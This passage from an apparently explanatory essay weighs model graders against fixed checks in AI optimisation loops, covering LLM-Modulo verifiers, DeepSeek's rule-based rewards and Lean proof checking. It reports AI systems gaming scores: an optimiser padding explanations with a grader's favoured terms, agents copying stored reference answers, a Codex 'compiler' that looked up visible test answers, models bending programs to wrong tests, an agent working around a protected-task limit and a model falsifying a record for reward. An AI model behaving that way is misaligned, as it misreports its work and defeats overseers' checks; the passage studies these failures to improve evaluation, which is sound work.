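LCO does better than having no defence in every row, and it far outperforms the alternatives on GPT-4's tweets. But the paper overstates its results. It says that LCO reduced toxicity growth more than all the other defences on every model, although Goal Priority did better on GPT-3.5 and Qwen. It also says that LCO had the lowest unsafe-action rate on every model, when LCO tied with Goal Priority on GPT-3.5 and with Self-Defense on GPT-4.

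The paper also gives conflicting unsafe-action rates for LCO. The main results put the rate at 7.0% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a second table, which compares LCO with its separate parts, puts it at 2.1% for GPT-3.5 and 0.7% for GPT-4. All the other LCO figures match across the two tables. The abstract uses the higher rate for GPT-4, so that rate is safer to quote. LCO does better than having no defence on either set of numbers, but how much better it does than the simpler methods depends on which set is right.

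LCO puts graders inside the loop and then uses closely related graders to measure the result. The Perspective API helps choose which tweets to build on and also supplies the toxicity scores in the table, so tweets that score as less toxic without being so would look like a success. For the tool tasks, GPT-4o selects the actions and GPT-4 judges the outcome, and the two may miss the same errors. Wan and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human labels and found that it picked the safe and effective action in 92.5% of test cases. That supports using GPT-4o as a selector, but it is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4o performs when another model keeps generating candidates for it to choose from.

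The measure of helpfulness has a similar problem, because its scoring guide takes off points for unsafe behaviour. GPT-3.5 scored 6.24 out of 10 both with and without LCO, which Wan and colleagues read as no loss of usefulness. But an agent that became much safer and stayed equally capable should have scored higher, as GPT-3.5 did with Goal Priority (8.41), so LCO probably made it complete less of the work. LCO with five candidates also raised the average number of model calls per task from 4.6 to 34.5.

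### Learning a grader's vocabulary

The tweets became more toxic while the model pursued engagement, and nobody had shown that engagement was measured incorrectly. A case from Wahi's production loops is closer to what critics of model grading have in mind, because the score in that case was misleading.

In this system, an agent reviewed contracts for breaches of company policy. For each clause, it had to decide whether there was a breach, quote the relevant words and explain its reasons. A model grader compared the explanation with a human reviewer's and passed it if the two meant the same. When the agent failed, one model diagnosed the failures and a second drafted changes to the agent's prompt. The optimiser detected that the grader gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of them. As mentioned earlier,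 this change raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent more precise at finding defects.

According to Wahi, this happened because copying the vocabulary was an easier way to score than finding defects more precisely. No one had told the optimiser about the grader's preference, and the edit broke no rule. Anyone who watched only the pass rate would have seen a large improvement. Because the system saved the prompt, the stock passage would appear in every later review.

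Part of the rise may have come from correcting a grading error. Wahi also describes a correct explanation that the grader failed because a standard phrase was missing. If the grader had been failing many such explanations, adding the phrases would have let some good answers pass, and the new rate would be more accurate for those cases. Human ratings of the explanations before and after the change would show whether this happened. Precision in finding defects can't, because it measures whether the agent found the right problems, not how well it explained them. Even so, the optimiser improved the wording and not the analysis, and a higher score could have come from either.

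The evidence is also sparse. The compliance test sets had at most 19 cases each, and Wahi ran each measurement once. If the 23.1% and 80.0% figures both come from one of these sets, they must cover different numbers of cases, because 23.1% must be 3 out of 13 and no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%. All the models belonged to one family, and the system isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

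Two other studies of prompt optimisation offer similar evidence. *PrefPO* (2026) uses the name "prompt hacking" for optimised prompts that game the evaluation criteria, and reports that they can lower the quality of responses in ways the target score does not capture. A language model identified the hacking, by majority vote over three runs. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimised prompts for answering legal questions and found that the resulting prompts depended on how strict the grader was. Strict graders led to narrow, case-specific prompts that tended to overfit, while lenient graders led to broader ones. Prompts optimised for a lenient grader transferred better to a strict grader than the other way round, and sometimes beat prompts optimised for the strict grader directly. Some of what these loops learned was therefore specific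 to one grader. But optimisation also improved on the starting prompts in every area of law, jurisdiction and language tested, so a loop can fit its own grader and still improve the score under others.

### Whether newer models do the same

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and even the newest models in Wan and colleagues' rerun date from 2024. The rerun gives only mixed support for the idea that more capable models will notice when they are drifting from what the user wants. GPT-4 acted unsafely with tools less often than GPT-3.5, but its tweets grew more toxic more often. Wahi's loops used a leading model family released in 2026, and their outputs still came to use the words the grader favoured.

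Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *COBALT* on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Each model wrote a program, ran it against a few visible tests, saw one test it had failed, and revised the program, up to eight times. The researchers had swapped the expected answers of two visible tests in each of 184 problems, so no correct program could pass them all. Hidden tests with correct answers measured whether the program worked.

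All six models tested got worse over the rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined with each attempt, although it improved steadily when the tests were right. GPT-5 damaged its program to satisfy a wrong test, then often undid the damage when it next saw a correct one. This behaviour appeared in 30 problems for GPT-5 and 57 for Claude. Blatant cheating, such as writing in the expected answer for one input, was fairly rare for most models. More often, a model treated its earlier reading of the problem as mistaken and began to solve a different one.

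This partly answers the objection, with two reservations. The faulty feedback came from a fixed check, so the experiment shows that newer models will follow a bad signal, but not that model graders supply one. It's also debatable whether this is hacking, since a programmer who trusts a test over their own reading of the problem is making an honest mistake. Either way, the loop produces a program that fits the feedback and fails the task, but the remedy may differ. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on examples with wrong tests, and its identified errors fell from 855 to 85. The model learned to distrust feedback, which also made its results slightly worse on a separate set of problems where the feedback was sound.

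### Whether simulated readers are good enough

The 2024 experiment used simulated people, as Jane Pan and colleagues point out, and in Wan and colleagues' rerun GPT-3.5 judged which tweets were more engaging. No member of the public read the tweets. Language models may associate hostile tweets with high engagement. If so, the experiment shows a stereotype in the models and is weak evidence about real audiences.

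Wan and colleagues also ran a version in which four copies of a model competed, with GPT-3.5 as the grader. Each round, it chose the most engaging tweet as the starting point for all four. Toxicity grew in 50.0% of runs for GPT-3.5 and 68.9% for GPT-4, slightly less often than when a single model revised its own tweets without a grader. This suggests that much of the toxicity came from how the author model revised tweets to be more engaging, rather than from the grader's choices.

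A larger study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), trained two small models on an audience's choices. The models wrote social media posts about news articles, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters, chose between pairs of posts. After training, Qwen3-8B won 57.5% of comparisons with its original version. The share of its posts that contained disinformation, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama-3.1-8B also became more engaging, winning 52.4% of comparisons, but its share of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. So more engagement doesn't always bring more harm, even with the same audience and training method.

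El and Zou tested one result on real people. Participants saw pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after, and they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). So what pleases a simulated audience can please a real one too. But in that setting, the share of pitches with false claims about the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The large rise in disinformation came from the social media task, which was not tested on real people. The simulations make harmful side effects plausible but don't show how large they would be on a real platform.

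### A gamed grader or an incomplete instruction

Jane Pan and colleagues also object that the tweet experiment tracked a side effect rather than a flawed score for the goal itself. If engagement really rose, the model did what it was asked, so the problem is in the instruction.

Wan and colleagues' comparison of LCO's parts roughly tests whether the trouble comes from an incomplete instruction. If it does, completing the instruction should remove most of it. With no defence, toxicity grew in 76.0% of GPT-4's runs. This fell to 41.7% when the model only listed specific limits beforehand, to 60.5% with candidate generation and selection but no listed limits, and to 36.7% with the full method. Most of the benefit therefore came from spelling out what the user had left unsaid. Goal Priority, a general reminder, only reduced the rate to 70.0%.

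That supports the objection well for tweets, but it doesn't cover every case. El and Zou found that harmful content increased under training even when the prompt told the models to stay truthful, so a strong enough incentive can override a written limit. In the case of the protected to-do item, the user hadn't mentioned protected tasks, but the agent had just read about the limit in the system's error message and still tried to get around it. A longer instruction might have prevented this, but the agent already had the information it needed.

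The contract case is the hardest to explain as the result of an incomplete instruction. An advertiser who cares only about attention might accept toxic tweets if people really read them, but a client who wants policy breaches found and explained gains nothing from a paragraph of stock terms. The grader was supposed to check whether two explanations meant the same thing, but the optimiser exploited its tendency to accept the right words instead.

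## The case for giving fixed checks the final say

The optimiser in the contract case found wording that got a favourable grade from a model grader. This wouldn't work on a unit test, because the result depends only on what the code does. That is the main reason developers hard-code some of their checks. A fixed check also gives the same work the same result every time, so resubmitting an unchanged draft can't improve its grade. It usually takes very little compute to run, and a reviewer can read the rule and work out beforehand what it will reject, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

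Code can test only what someone has expressed as a rule, so few people who favor fixed checks want to drop model graders. They care about which verdict counts when a fixed check and a model grader disagree. Wahi, whose production loops supplied the contract case, would demote the model grader "from oracle to advisor".

Fixed checks should have the final say because language-model graders can misjudge work. One grader gave a library 4 out of 5 and called its error handling defensive, although the library silently discarded errors. In another case, an agent flagged a contract clause's initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal, which broke the policy the agent was enforcing. The grader failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in the same clause.

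A program that searches for discarded errors would have flagged the library however tidy it looked. But no simple rule ranks a three-year commitment above a typing error, and Wahi lists misjudged severity as an open problem. The design that follows limits the damage a grader's bad judgement can do, but doesn't improve the judgement itself.

### Separate roles and an acceptance rule

Wahi's system improves an agent by rewriting its prompt. Four components share the work, and none of them can both propose a change and apply it. The Orchestrator, a coordinating agent, is the only one that can run tests, open files or edit the prompt. The other three are language models that see only the text the Orchestrator sends them and start each iteration with no memory of the last. One iteration runs as follows:

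1. The Orchestrator runs the agent on a set of training cases and collects the failures.
2. The *Critic* reads the prompt and the failures, and diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest new wording, because a model that does both jobs can invent a diagnosis to fit its edit.
3. The *Optimizer* turns the diagnosis into a small patch to the prompt.
4. The Orchestrator puts the patch through four fixed checks.
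5. The *Teacher*, a model grader, reads the patch and judges whether it is general, concise, consistent with the rest of the prompt and possible for the agent to follow.
6. If the patch passes both stages, the Orchestrator applies it and runs the training cases again.
7. If the pass rate has dropped, the Critic and the Optimizer try to repair the patch. If they fail, the Orchestrator restores the old prompt.

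The Optimizer gets up to three attempts to answer each kind of rejection before the iteration ends.

The four fixed checks are crude, and none of them tests whether a patch is a good idea. The first rejects a patch that adds more than one worked example. The second rejects more than two edits to the instructions, or more than five when the Critic has called for a restructuring. The third scans the text for phrases that tell the agent to open files, browse, run commands or call outside services. The fourth applies the patch provisionally and checks that the prompt still parses and still specifies the same form of output.

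The acceptance rule is short enough to write out. Let S be the current prompt, p the patch and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes all four fixed checks, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1,

where ∧ means "and". It then keeps the patch only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S),

where R is the share of training cases that the agent passes.

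In Wahi's formula, the fixed checks and the Teacher can each veto a patch, so the Teacher's approval cannot override a rejection by the fixed checks.

The last gate is the measured pass rate, but a fixed check doesn't always produce it. In the compliance suites, code compares the agent's yes-or-no verdict and quotation with a human reviewer's, while a model grader compares the explanations. In the two suites with free-form answers, a model grader decides every pass, so the last gate is a fixed comparison between two numbers that a model produced. The patch that raised the pass rate for explanations by adding stock vocabulary would have passed that gate, so the Teacher would have had to reject it.

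Wahi keeps the Teacher because mechanical checks can't answer some questions. Suppose a patch forbids contract terms longer than a certain number of months. If the number comes from a published standard, the rule will hold for new contracts. If the Optimizer inferred it from three failing cases, the rule may fit only the test set. The wording could be identical either way, so scanning the text can't show where the number came from. The Teacher also looks for runs of about ten or more words copied from a training case. That seems an odd job for a model, since a short program would do it more reliably.

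The order of the gates also saves money. In a run on 100 cases, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while running the test cases used about 45 million. It therefore makes sense to run the free checks first, then call the Teacher once, and rerun the tests only for patches that pass both.

### Held-out and planted cases

A prompt can improve on its training cases by memorising them. To detect this, the Orchestrator sets some cases aside at the start, with the same proportion of passes and failures as the whole suite, and never changes the split. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher don't see these held-out cases. Even the Orchestrator records only the overall pass rate on them, because the loop could fit the prompt to a list of failures. If the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out cases, the system issues a warning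 that doesn't block the patch.

The method needs more cases than Wahi usually had. Seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases and therefore no held-out part. On the largest suite, one optimisation pass raised the rate by 11.1 points on the training cases (nine of 81) and by 10.5 points on the held-out cases (two of 19). Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of general improvement. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case, so the held-out gain is encouraging but small.

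The practice of planting impossible cases began by accident. In a suite of 47 contract cases, one reference answer required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal breach, which no honest analysis would do. In early runs, agents could open files, and the workspace still contained the results of earlier evaluations, including the reference answers. Agents copied these answers and passed all 47 cases, and their pass on the impossible case exposed the copying. After Wahi removed the files and the tools, the same agent passed 68.1% of the cases. Five other suites had also shown perfect scores, which fell to between 35.3% and 88.9% after the same change.

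Wahi now deliberately includes an impossible case, and a perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result or promotes the prompt. Because this check depends only on the outcome, it can reveal cheating by methods nobody has thought of. But it would miss an agent that copied some answers and failed the impossible case. It would also miss a prompt that exploited the grader's biases without solving that case. The technique therefore guards against stolen answers but is of little use against a biased grader.

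### Thirteen rejections in about fifty iterations

Over about 50 iterations on ten suites, Wahi recorded 13 occasions on which a fixed rule rejected or reversed a change:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
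| An agent passed a case that no honest run can pass | 1 |

Wahi describes each of these events as a corrupted or regressed promotion that did not happen, which is too generous. The two patches with too many examples seem to have followed instructions that allowed three examples per turn, while the fixed check, in a separate file, allowed one. Wahi reports elsewhere in the paper that a fault in the scoring code led the automatic selection step to promote the placeholder change, and only a person caught it. Excluding these three events leaves ten.

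The six reversals are the most informative cases. Each of those patches had passed the fixed checks, and the Teacher had approved it. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is consistent with a fall from eight passes to three in the smallest suite, which has nine cases, and such a fall is well beyond the one-case variation between runs. Some of the other five reversals could be due to noise, however, because the rule reverses a change after any drop.

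The reversals are good evidence for running the changed system and measuring the result, because neither the Teacher nor the text scans could predict the agent's behavior from the patch alone. The reversals are weaker evidence for preferring code-based checks to model judgments, since a model grader helped produce many of the pass rates.

As with the vocabulary case, Wahi's evidence comes from small suites, single runs and one model family. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control to a companion paper, so this evidence can't show how much worse the loop would have done without the checks. None of the checks fired in the 100-case run, which Wahi calls the ordinary situation. The text scan catches only phrases on its list. Because the Optimizer has the Teacher's earlier objections available while it revises, a patch that passes on the third attempt may be a better patch or may only be better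 at satisfying the Teacher.

### Outside verifiers for plans

Contract reviews are hard to score without some human or model judgement. Planning problems allow a cleaner test because a program can decide whether a plan works. In the ICML position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. They proposed using the models to suggest ideas and outside verifiers to decide whether the plans are correct.

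In an LLM-Modulo framework, a language model writes a plan and a group of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes or whether the plan stays within a budget. One hard critic is VAL, a program that steps through a plan written in a formal planning language to check that it leads from the starting state to the goal. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge qualities such as style. A controller combines the critics' objections into the next prompt. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it, so approval from the soft critics isn't enough.

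People help build the critics for each type of problem and clarify each request, but they don't take part in the rounds of revision. Kambhampati and colleagues give two reasons for this, the labour involved and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by reading its questioner's reactions. Similarly, someone who keeps prompting a model until the answer is right may be supplying the answer.

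GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of problems in Blocks World, a task of rearranging stacks of blocks. With VAL checking its plans for up to 15 rounds, its success rate rose to 82%, and it reached 70% in a logistics domain. When the Blocks World objects and actions were given disguised names, the success rate with VAL was only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. On a travel-planning test, automatic critics multiplied the success rate by six, though the best earlier methods had reached only 0.7% with GPT-3.5.

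VAL therefore guarantees that any plan it accepts is valid under its description of the world, but not that the model will find such a plan. If the description omits a rule, VAL will accept plans that break that rule. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having language models help write these descriptions and human experts approve them.

A related experiment replaced the verifier with the model itself. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour a network so that no two linked points match. The other two were Blocks World and its disguised version. The percentages solved were:

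| | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies right or wrong | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking made three of the four results worse, while checking with a program improved all four. Most of GPT-4's errors as a checker were not the kind that feed reward hacking. In a separate test on graph colouring, it accepted 25 of 382 wrong answers but rejected 113 of 118 right ones, so the loop kept discarding good solutions until it ran out of rounds. In Blocks World, where self-checking helped, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of the correct plans, though it accepted 19% of the wrong ones.

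Stechly and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback adds little to a bare verdict. Their results support this for three of the problems, but in Blocks World, naming the first error raised the result from 60% to 87%. The last column shows results without feedback. This is best-of-n sampling with a grader that makes no mistakes, so extra samples can only help. If every Game of 24 puzzle had the same 5% chance of success on each attempt, 15 independent attempts would solve 54% of them. The measured figure was 28%, presumably because the model could not solve some puzzles however often it tried.

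The general claim that language models can't reason has held up poorly. In October 2026, seven mathematicians who work with proof-checking software described AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems" (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*). The case for an outside verifier remains, because better author models still make mistakes. Developers had also started using such verifiers in training, which helped produce the better models.

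### Rule-based rewards in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. DeepSeek used fixed rules to set the rewards for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *Sailing by the Stars* describes one type of reward for accuracy, such as a correct mathematical answer or code that passes its unit tests, and another for format, such as placing the reasoning between the required markers.

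DeepSeek had explained this preference a month earlier in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the model that R1 builds on. For mathematics, the company asked for the final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could check it. For programming, it ran test cases. The report recommends rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, says that R1's developers avoided neural reward models in large-scale training for the same reason, to prevent reward hacking.

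*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports that reward hacking appeared when DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, and illustrates it with a decline in performance on complex reasoning tasks.

Even so, DeepSeek relied on fixed checks for questions with a right answer and kept model-based rewards for the rest. A later stage of R1's training added model-based rewards for helpfulness and safety alongside the rules for reasoning, and V3's training used a reward model for tasks such as creative writing.

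R1's success doesn't prove that accurate rules caused its gains. *Sailing by the Stars* cites work in which random or incorrect rewards worked as well as correct rewards for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. For such a model, improvement during training is poor evidence that the reward measured the right thing.

### Proof checkers as graders

As of 2026, mathematics offers the clearest case for fixed checks, because a program can examine the whole argument as well as the answer. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. The compiler accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic from definitions and results it has already accepted. Avigad and colleagues expect AI systems to write such proofs as they work, constantly check them with the compiler and automatically drop faulty reasoning, so the compiler would have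 the final say in the grading loop.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

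About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Supporters of proof checkers would predict this, since the compiler rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign. But it is weak statistical evidence. All three withdrawals resulted from one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so that mistake would probably have appeared in manuscripts without code even if the code made no difference.

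OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a stronger example. The company's model found solutions that break down in finite time, and OpenAI published a proof in ordinary language and a Lean version. Avigad and colleagues call the ordinary-language proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that the solution is correct. A human reader would have struggled to reach that verdict, and a model grader's approval would have been much weaker evidence.

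Running the check can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by its model Claude. The author's computer ran out of memory, and compiling the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Xena post also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof.

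### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to make sure that this statement is the theorem they had in mind. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, because no proof would compile. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement contained an extra condition that no numbers satisfy, such as n being both above and below 3, Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

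Code can also prove a true and relevant statement that is not the main one. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

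The same distinction applies to OpenAI's six papers of December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, a space that has the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture. The accepted proof doesn't cover the papers' broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spaces.

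Comparing two statements is often easy for an expert, but a statement may depend on definitions that nobody has checked. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library that AI wrote. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions in the classification. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This makes some sense, because if the list omitted a group, the classification would be false, and a false statement should have no proof. But it means that people are relying on the proof as evidence that the statement is right.

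A correct proof of the right theorem can still be of little use. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise the mathematician Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A human team that was already preparing its own version of the eight-dimensional case threw the generated code away because it found that cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again. As Avigad and colleagues point out, the theorems were never seriously in doubt. The team needed code that other mathematicians could build on, which the compiler doesn't test for.

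## The case that fixed checks fail under pressure too

The Lean compiler checks every step of a proof, but most fixed checks examine far less. A unit test compares one output with one expected answer, and a scoring script may only count matching words. Some researchers therefore treat a fixed check as another proxy score, narrower than a model grader's and sometimes easier to satisfy with bad work. Because a fixed check applies the same rule every time, an exploit that works once keeps working.

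### Errors in scoring code and labels

Several failures in Wahi's production loops came from the code and data around the model grader. One early loop tried to improve a grader that scored software from 1 to 5. An optimiser rewrote the grader's instructions, and a script calculated the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the grader's scores and the reference scores:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

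where ŷᵢ is the grader's score for item i, yᵢ is the reference score and N is the number of items. In one rewrite, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then wrote loose prose that contained no scores. The program that extracted the scores silently entered a 3 wherever one was missing, and the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the empty rubric because it had the lower error.

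Suppose, for example, that the reference scores for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and a generous grader gives them 4, 4 and 5. Its average error is 1.33, but it correctly ranks the last program highest. Giving every program a 3 halves the error to 0.67 but doesn't show which program is better. A second script that tested whether better programs got higher scores would have exposed the empty rubric.

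The opposite mistake also occurred when a change to an agent's prompt made it return a list of findings where the scoring script expected a single record. The findings were correct, but the script crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the agent scored 0% and the loop discarded a good change.

Another script checked whether the agent had quoted the right part of a contract. If A is the set of words in the agent's quotation and B the set in the reference quotation, the answer passed when

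|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5,

that is, when the two shared at least half of all the words that appeared in either. Agents often quoted only the operative sentence, or used an ellipsis to skip standard wording, as human reviewers do. People judged these answers correct, but the script failed them. If the reference has 40 distinct words and the agent quotes the 18 that matter, the overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, which fails. If the agent quotes all 40 and adds 40 irrelevant ones, the overlap is 40/80, which passes. A loop trained on this check would learn to quote too much.

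The wrong label that led the optimiser to delete correct tax rules came from a similar default. The software that prepared the labels looked for a string in each record. If the string was missing, the software marked the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a breach. A model grader then applied the label, but a comparison in code would have given the same result. Held-out cases might not have revealed the damage, because the same software labelled them. The deletion would also have satisfied the last condition of Wahi's acceptance rule, since it raised the measured pass rate.

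### Software that passes its visible tests

These faults are easy to repair once somebody finds them. Tests that work as intended but cover too little are harder to deal with. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, an agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that it could run while it worked, while a second set stayed hidden.

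The visible tests try one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets. The researchers subtract one pass rate from the other:

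Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

Nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under three search methods. The gap grew with the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length (the paper's abstract gives 28). But length explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it poorly predicts the gap on any single task.

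The most blatant case came from a task to build a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method chose between them without a model grader and kept the table because it scored higher.

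Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't use columns from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Combining features is harder than building them one by one, so an honest programmer who ran out of time would also leave a gap. A program that fails every test has no gap. The gap is better read as how much the visible score overstates the software's quality, which matters to a developer who relies on that score whether or not the agent cheated.

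When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and it barely changed on several other tasks. Extra tests seem to help when the agent can do the work and only lacked a signal that it was needed.

A large test suite can still omit a whole requirement, as happened with a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed more than 900 test programs that developers commonly use to validate compilers. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. The original suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. The 14.5-point gap probably understates the weakness, because 150 of the 299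 hidden tests came from the same suite the developers had used.

### Gains that disappear in real use

An earlier version of the same study followed agents as they tried to improve code over 100 steps. It used three models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. In KernelBench, the agents optimised small routines that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the routine on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In ALE-Bench, the agents wrote programs for problems such as scheduling and packing, with some test cases visible and the full set hidden.

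In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those in ALE-Bench, the visible score improved without any real gain. Longer searches made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

Some of these cases are honest attempts with disappointing results. If a routine takes up 1% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only half a per cent, which ordinary variation between runs can hide. The study counted any hidden speed-up of zero or less as hacking, so it could have misclassified a real but tiny improvement. The growth with more steps is harder to explain this way, and it fits the pattern in which easy improvements come early and more errors in the score turn up in later steps.

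The researchers also asked the agent to review its own history for signs of hacking. When a jump in the visible score triggered the review, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

### Learning to obey a wrong test

A test can also be wrong. In the COBALT experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that all six models damaged programs to satisfy wrong tests. Each problem's other tests remained correct, so a model could in principle have noticed the conflict.

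Their results for small models also suggest that training against correct tests makes this weakness worse. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write programs, rewarding them for passing accurate tests. The models became better programmers. But when they later received wrong tests as feedback, hacking errors rose from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other, Qwen3 8B.

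The mix of errors also changed. Before training, Qwen3 wrote the expected answer directly into its program in 73 of its 229 errors. Afterwards it did so in 435 of 855, making this its most common error. GPT-5 sorted the errors into types, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 47 of 50 examples. Over repeated revisions, the trained model's share of correct programs fell from 47.0% to 41.4%.

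The likely explanation is that a model trained on reliable tests learns to treat tests as correct, which helps unless a test is faulty. As noted earlier, adding wrong tests to the training data removed most of the errors, so training on code doesn't inevitably produce this habit. But developers can only prepare a model for faulty tests if they know their own tests may be wrong.

### Exploits found by reflection

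In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeated attempts could lead a model to exploits it would never find in one try. They gave OpenAI models tasks with a fixed reward function. After a low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again with its earlier attempts still in its context. Its weights did not change. In the main task, the model could earn the reward only by making a record show work it had not done.

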